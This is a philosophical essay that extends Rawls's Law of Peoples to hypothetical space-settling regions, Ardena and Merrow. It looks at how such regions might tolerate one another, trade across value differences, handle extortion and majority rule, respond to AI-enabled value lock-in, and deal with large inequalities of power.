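If Ardena's neighbors settle their doubts about its AI systems and recognize it as decent, they owe it equal standing, but they might not keep granting it for centuries. Rawls expected toleration between countries to last because of what he believed about peoples and how they change. He never asked whether those beliefs would hold for the regions of a divided civilization, so readers have to infer the answer from his account and from recent writing about the far future.

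### Caring about what happens elsewhere

Rawls wrote that a liberal people tries to assure reasonable justice for all peoples as well as for its own citizens, and that every just or decent government should promote human rights abroad. But a liberal people may demand only that others honor the Law of Peoples. Once its neighbors meet that minimum, it attends to its own institutions and independence.

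A region with universe-wide values, such as wanting the universe to contain as little suffering or as much value as possible, has no reason to limit its concern to what happens inside its own borders. Whereas Rawls's peoples reject, as a first principle, accepting losses for the sake of larger gains to others, a region of committed utilitarians would accept such losses and want other regions to do the same.

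Rawls did leave room for peoples with worldwide ambitions, such as those that seek converts abroad. But many believers think forced worship is worthless, so their faith gives them a reason for restraint. A region that wants to prevent suffering may lack such a reason, because sparing animals pain achieves its aim even if it takes an invasion to do so.

Ardena's official doctrine favors making things by hand. Suppose its settlers also slaughter 100 million animals a year by hand, using painful methods, and refuse to use machines that would make the killing painless. In the neighboring region of Merrow, nearly everyone wants to end suffering wherever it occurs. Ardena violates no human right on Rawls's list, which does not protect animals, but Merrow's citizens think Ardena's slaughterhouses are among the worst things in the universe.

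Rawls distinguished the political case for intervention, which appeals to the Law of Peoples, from moral or religious cases, which appeal to citizens' comprehensive doctrines. He thought the political case had to prevail if peace among different societies was to be stable. Merrow could therefore condemn the slaughter but not impose sanctions to stop it.

Merrow might instead prefer a higher common minimum that forbids painful slaughter everywhere, or a bargain in which it pays Ardena to use the machines. Suppose Ardena would accept any payment worth more than two star systems, Merrow would pay up to ten, and they agree on five.

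| Arrangement | What Ardena gets | What Merrow gets |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration | It keeps its methods and its equal standing | The right to object, but no reduction in suffering unless Ardena changes its mind |
| Higher common minimum | It loses its methods and receives nothing in return | An end to the painful slaughter, but also a duty to obey any other rules that regions add to the minimum |
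| Paid bargain | Five star systems for a change it would have made for just over two | An end to the painful slaughter for half of what it would have paid |

Toleration is very demanding for Merrow, which has to watch 100 million animals die each year. Unlike members of a decent society who suffer injustice, these animals cannot object through consultation.

A higher minimum would satisfy Merrow in this case, but other regions could use the same procedure against it. If enough of them shared Ardena's doctrine, they might add a rule against living among machines. Merrow could accept that risk if it expected to win most such disputes, but a region unsure of its future allies has a reason to keep the minimum low.

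The bargain is better than toleration by each side's own standards. Rawls's principles allow peoples to make treaties, and nothing in them clearly rules out this one. Rawls does say that liberal governments should not subsidize liberal reform abroad, but Merrow would be buying a change in farming, not in Ardena's constitution, and Ardena could refuse without losing anything it already had.

Ardena might still find the offer insulting. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargains between groups with different values, Tomasik (2013) notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to give it up. They are more willing to exchange it for something else sacred. If Ardena regards handwork as sacred, Merrow might do better by promising to keep its own machines out of a star system that Ardena's settlers revere.

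### Trades, threats and votes

Bargains like this could matter on a much larger scale. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine whether people who disagree about morality could still reach a very good future. They think that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, trade between moral views is the most likely way to get there.

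Groups can gain from trade when they value different things. One may want habitable planets while another wants stars for energy, or one may care most about nearby resources while another doesn't care about distance. They can also create what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise, built by a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mostly about wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to find many such trades, make them easy to arrange, and write contracts that neither side can break.

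They expect smaller gains when each side values every additional galaxy as much as the last and does not care when it gets them. Regions with universe-wide values may well think this way. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds that if two such groups start with a galaxy each, trade can at most double what each of them gets. Even to achieve that, they would need a way of using the two galaxies that was almost ideal for both groups.

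Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total amount of resources as fixed. One civilization could specialize in spaceship engines and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain from sharing the results, because more of the universe moves permanently out of reach every year. Regions therefore have a good reason to cooperate even if they have nothing else in common, but this does not help Merrow with Ardena's slaughterhouses, and faster ships might even let Ardena build more of them.

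Larger gains are possible when many groups share a goal that each cares about only slightly. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy filled with copies of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. Without an agreement, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, so she is a thousand times better off.

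However, each person would do even better if the others kept the agreement and she did not. Governments usually solve this problem through taxes, and the essay warns against futures with millions of independent societies and nothing to make them contribute. A body like Rawls's Confederation of Peoples might fund some shared goals from its members' dues, but regions that disliked a project would have little reason to stay and pay for it.

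Threats could destroy the gains from trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, so even a few threats that people carry out could do enormous damage. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If people use 99 percent of resources well and 1 percent to carry out threats, the harm slightly exceeds the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried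 out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Merrow is especially vulnerable to extortion because it cares so much about suffering. Once it has given Ardena five star systems to change its methods, another region might open painful slaughterhouses just to get a similar deal for closing them. Merrow can treat the two cases differently by asking what each region would have done if Merrow had not existed. Ardena would have slaughtered its animals anyway, but the other region would not have opened its slaughterhouses. Making deals only with regions like Ardena would remove much of the incentive for extortion, although Merrow would sometimes have to guess at a region's motives.

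The eight principles of the Law of Peoples do not mention this kind of threat, but Rawls addressed pressure short of invasion in a footnote. He wrote that liberal peoples may go to war when a state harshly presses them to accept terms that no self-respecting liberal people could accept. He was thinking of Germany's apparent demands on France before the First World War. Creating suffering to extort resources resembles such pressure, and a region that did it would hardly be offering fair terms. A Law of Peoples for these regions could reasonably forbid it without adding to the list of human rights.

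MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn about majority rule, because a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. Suppose that 60 of 100 regions think giant computers are ugly and vote to ban them everywhere, while the other 40 want to fill such computers with happy digital minds. The ban would slightly improve the majority's view but deprive the minority of most of what it wants from the future. Rawls's short list and his principle of nonintervention would protect the 40 regions, as long as they kept the computers in their own territory and violated nobody's human rights. A longer list that most regions could extend by voting would leave the 40 at risk of such a ban.

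### Why a bargain is not a fair agreement

Whether each side accepts a bargain depends on what it could get without one. Tomasik imagines two equally strong groups, one that wants to preserve wild ecosystems and one that wants to end the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for total control, each has an even chance of getting 100 or nothing, an average of 50. They could instead agree to remove most of the suffering animals while keeping the species that the first group values most, which might give each side about 60.

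If the first group later became strong enough to have a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 90 from a fight and would no longer be content with 60. Tomasik accepts that bargains give more to those with more power. He thinks this conflicts with common ideas of fairness but sees no way to avoid it.

Rawls's second original position is meant to avoid this result by hiding from the parties how strong their peoples are. He denied that his theory was a compromise between power and justice, because "power itself determines what the compromise should be" unless justice limits how peoples use their power. The Law of Peoples would therefore stay the same if the balance of power shifted. An ordinary bargain between regions, by contrast, would be a modus vivendi that the stronger side might reopen.

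Unbreakable contracts would change this comparison. If AI systems could hold both groups to their agreement, each would keep getting 60 however strong the other became. The peace would then last without the allegiance that Rawls thought it needed. But such contracts would not make the original terms fair, and a region that signed one while weak might be bound forever by terms that reflected its weakness.

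Someone also has to check that each side is complying, which is difficult across great distances. If Ardena and Merrow are fifty light-years apart, an accusation and its answer take a century. Tomasik points out that a distant galaxy might destroy any inspectors sent to it, and that nobody could be sure what had happened. He suggests that each galaxy should contain a balance of groups that can keep one another in check. This might make agreements easier to enforce, but each region would no longer live by its own dominant values.

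Distance weakens Rawls's alternative too. He believed that closeness between peoples naturally weakens as institutions cover larger areas and cultural distances grow, and that this limits what a Law of Peoples can require of them. Regions that can exchange only a few messages in a lifetime might only slowly build the trust he hoped for, if they build it at all, though they might also have fewer reasons to fight.

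### Values that may never change

Rawls hoped that dissent would gradually change decent societies, including their ideas of the common good. Recent writers have asked whether AGI could stop such change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that such toleration could hold, because AGI would let an institution preserve its values, pursue them and prevent disruption for an extremely long time. In the past, foreign intervention, the aging and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society destabilized institutions. AI officials need not age, and they could keep an exact record of what the founders wanted. They could enforce Ardena's charter long after everyone who wrote it had died.

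MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that several events that could happen within our lifetimes might shape the future for an extremely long time. His examples include AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. He writes in *Is there anything we can do* that he is not very confident these events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them in better directions would be very valuable.

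Settling space might have this effect if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, whoever holds them after the first distribution could then, in principle, keep them indefinitely unless they chose to sell or give them away.

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can challenge. No such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent one from arising, and Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one. Robin Hanson, an economist, adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilization would face competition from aliens in roughly a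 billion years.

These are good objections to the idea that one set of values will control the whole future, but Rawls's case for patience has a problem even if no one dominates every region. Ardena's board needs to control only Ardena. If star systems are easy to defend, Ardena's neighbors may be unable to force change, and if they tolerate Ardena, they have promised not to try. Hanson's billion years would be little comfort to people in Ardena who wanted reform.

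Another of Goldstein and Salib's arguments applies better to a single region. They think that people who want to avoid moral truths have to isolate themselves, which usually makes them less competitive. A region that cut itself off from outside ideas might miss discoveries and fall behind its neighbors. But if its territory is easy to defend, it could fall far behind without losing any land. It would then change only if its rulers or members cared about what they were missing.

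Waiting for reform could do far more harm if rulers can make an unjust rule permanent. Suppose a society usually takes three generations to abolish such a rule, but there is a 1 percent chance that its rulers will entrench it for a million years, or 40,000 generations of 25 years each. That chance adds an average of 400 generations to the wait, more than a hundred times the usual delay. Liberal peoples might still owe the society respect, but they could no longer expect waiting to do little harm.

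Rawls's theory offers a way to respond without requiring every region to be liberal. In a decent society, consultation can influence the outcome. If no official in Ardena can change its charter, however strong the objections, then consulting the councils about the charter cannot do so. Other peoples could say that Ardena stopped being decent when it made its charter unchangeable, even though its laws had not changed. It would then lose its equal standing, which a benevolent absolutism also lacks.

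The same standard should apply to liberal regions. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it lets people remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies without bloodshed. A liberal region that used AI to make its whole constitution unchangeable would lose much of this advantage, because it could not correct any mistakes its founders had made. It could reasonably protect free speech and elections more strongly than other laws, because people need them to find and correct mistakes elsewhere.

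The prospect of permanence could also tempt regions to attack early. If Merrow expects Ardena to complete its defenses in ten years, it may think it has only that long to stop the slaughter. Rawls's principles forbid such a war because Ardena honors human rights and threatens nobody, so Merrow would have to pass up what might be its last chance. A treaty that kept every region's basic laws open to amendment would make this easier to accept, provided that outsiders could check whether regions were complying.

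### Respect between unequal regions

Merrow might eventually control 10,000 star systems while Ardena has one. Rawls required equal standing between peoples, not equal power or wealth. But he said history would have to show whether peace survived as some peoples became more successful than others.

The value of equal standing between such unequal regions depends partly on how easily the stronger one could conquer the weaker. If a single star system can hold off an attack by 10,000 others, Ardena can refuse Merrow's offers without fear. Strong defenses would then protect small regions from large ones, though they could also protect bad institutions from outside pressure. If attack is easier than defense, Ardena's independence depends on Merrow's restraint, and Ardena's government might hesitate to complain about anything Merrow did.

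Rawls agreed with Raymond Aron that peace between satisfied peoples lasts only if it is general. One strong state that sets out to expand is enough to restart the cycle of war. Among thousands of regions, the chance that at least one will do so may be high. If each of 1,000 regions had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning aggressive in a given century, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. The others would then need to defend themselves together, which is harder when help takes decades to arrive.

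Ardena could also be safe from Merrow without being respected by it. Merrow's citizens might have enhanced minds and live for thousands of years, and they might come to see Ardena's settlers as charming but unable to run their own affairs. Rawls forbade a decent government to dismiss dissenters as incompetent, and the same rule seems reasonable between regions. It would require Merrow to answer Ardena's arguments about a proposed treaty even if Merrow's AI systems had predicted them all. In Rawls's theory, a people's equality does not depend on how intelligent its members are, as long as they can understand fair terms and keep to them.

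A large difference in knowledge can still make an agreement unfair. Ardena's board might sign away mining rights without realizing what Merrow's engineers could do with them. Rawls's standards of fair trade might have to include access to independent advice when regions are this unequal. Merrow would lose some bargaining power, but it could accept that more easily if it wanted Ardena to keep the agreement for reasons other than fear.

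### When far more beings live under a tolerated wrong

Rawls gave every people one representative, so in his theory a rule barring unbelievers from high office counts the same whether ten million people live under it or ten trillion. This can seem like a mistake to someone who cares about individuals, since a million times as many people suffer the injustice in the larger society.

But a larger population also contains more people who value the society's institutions. Suppose that 10 percent of Ardena's ten million residents object to the rule on high office and the rest support it. If the population grows to ten trillion and the proportions stay the same, objectors increase from one million to one trillion and supporters from nine million to nine trillion. If the supporters' attachment to their institutions was a good reason for outsiders to hold back before, growth alone does not weaken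 that reason.

The number of people affected matters more when the effort and harm involved in acting do not rise with the population. A diplomatic protest takes about the same effort whether it helps a million people or a trillion, so the case for protesting becomes stronger as Ardena grows. A war, by contrast, would probably do more harm as the population grew, since more people would be in danger. The number of victims is presumably part of what makes a human rights violation grave enough for Rawls to allow intervention. For wrongs that do not breach his minimum, however, he gave numbers no role. If they had one, a region could lose its equal standing because its population had grown, even if its laws had not changed.

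The argument from supporters also fails when the victims multiply faster than the people who benefit. Ardena has two billion AI systems, or 200 for each resident. If it later has 200,000 for each resident, the possible harm per resident would be a thousand times greater, but the residents' attachment to their way of life would not have grown. Merrow would then have a much stronger reason to object, even if it were still unsure whether the systems could suffer.

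A bargain could become more attractive in such a case. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could pay others to use slightly more expensive algorithms that do not cause it. Finding a painless way to train AI systems might cost Merrow a great deal, but it could then send the method to every other region for almost nothing. Ardena would keep its charter, councils and machines, and would give up only a training method that its residents had probably never thought about.
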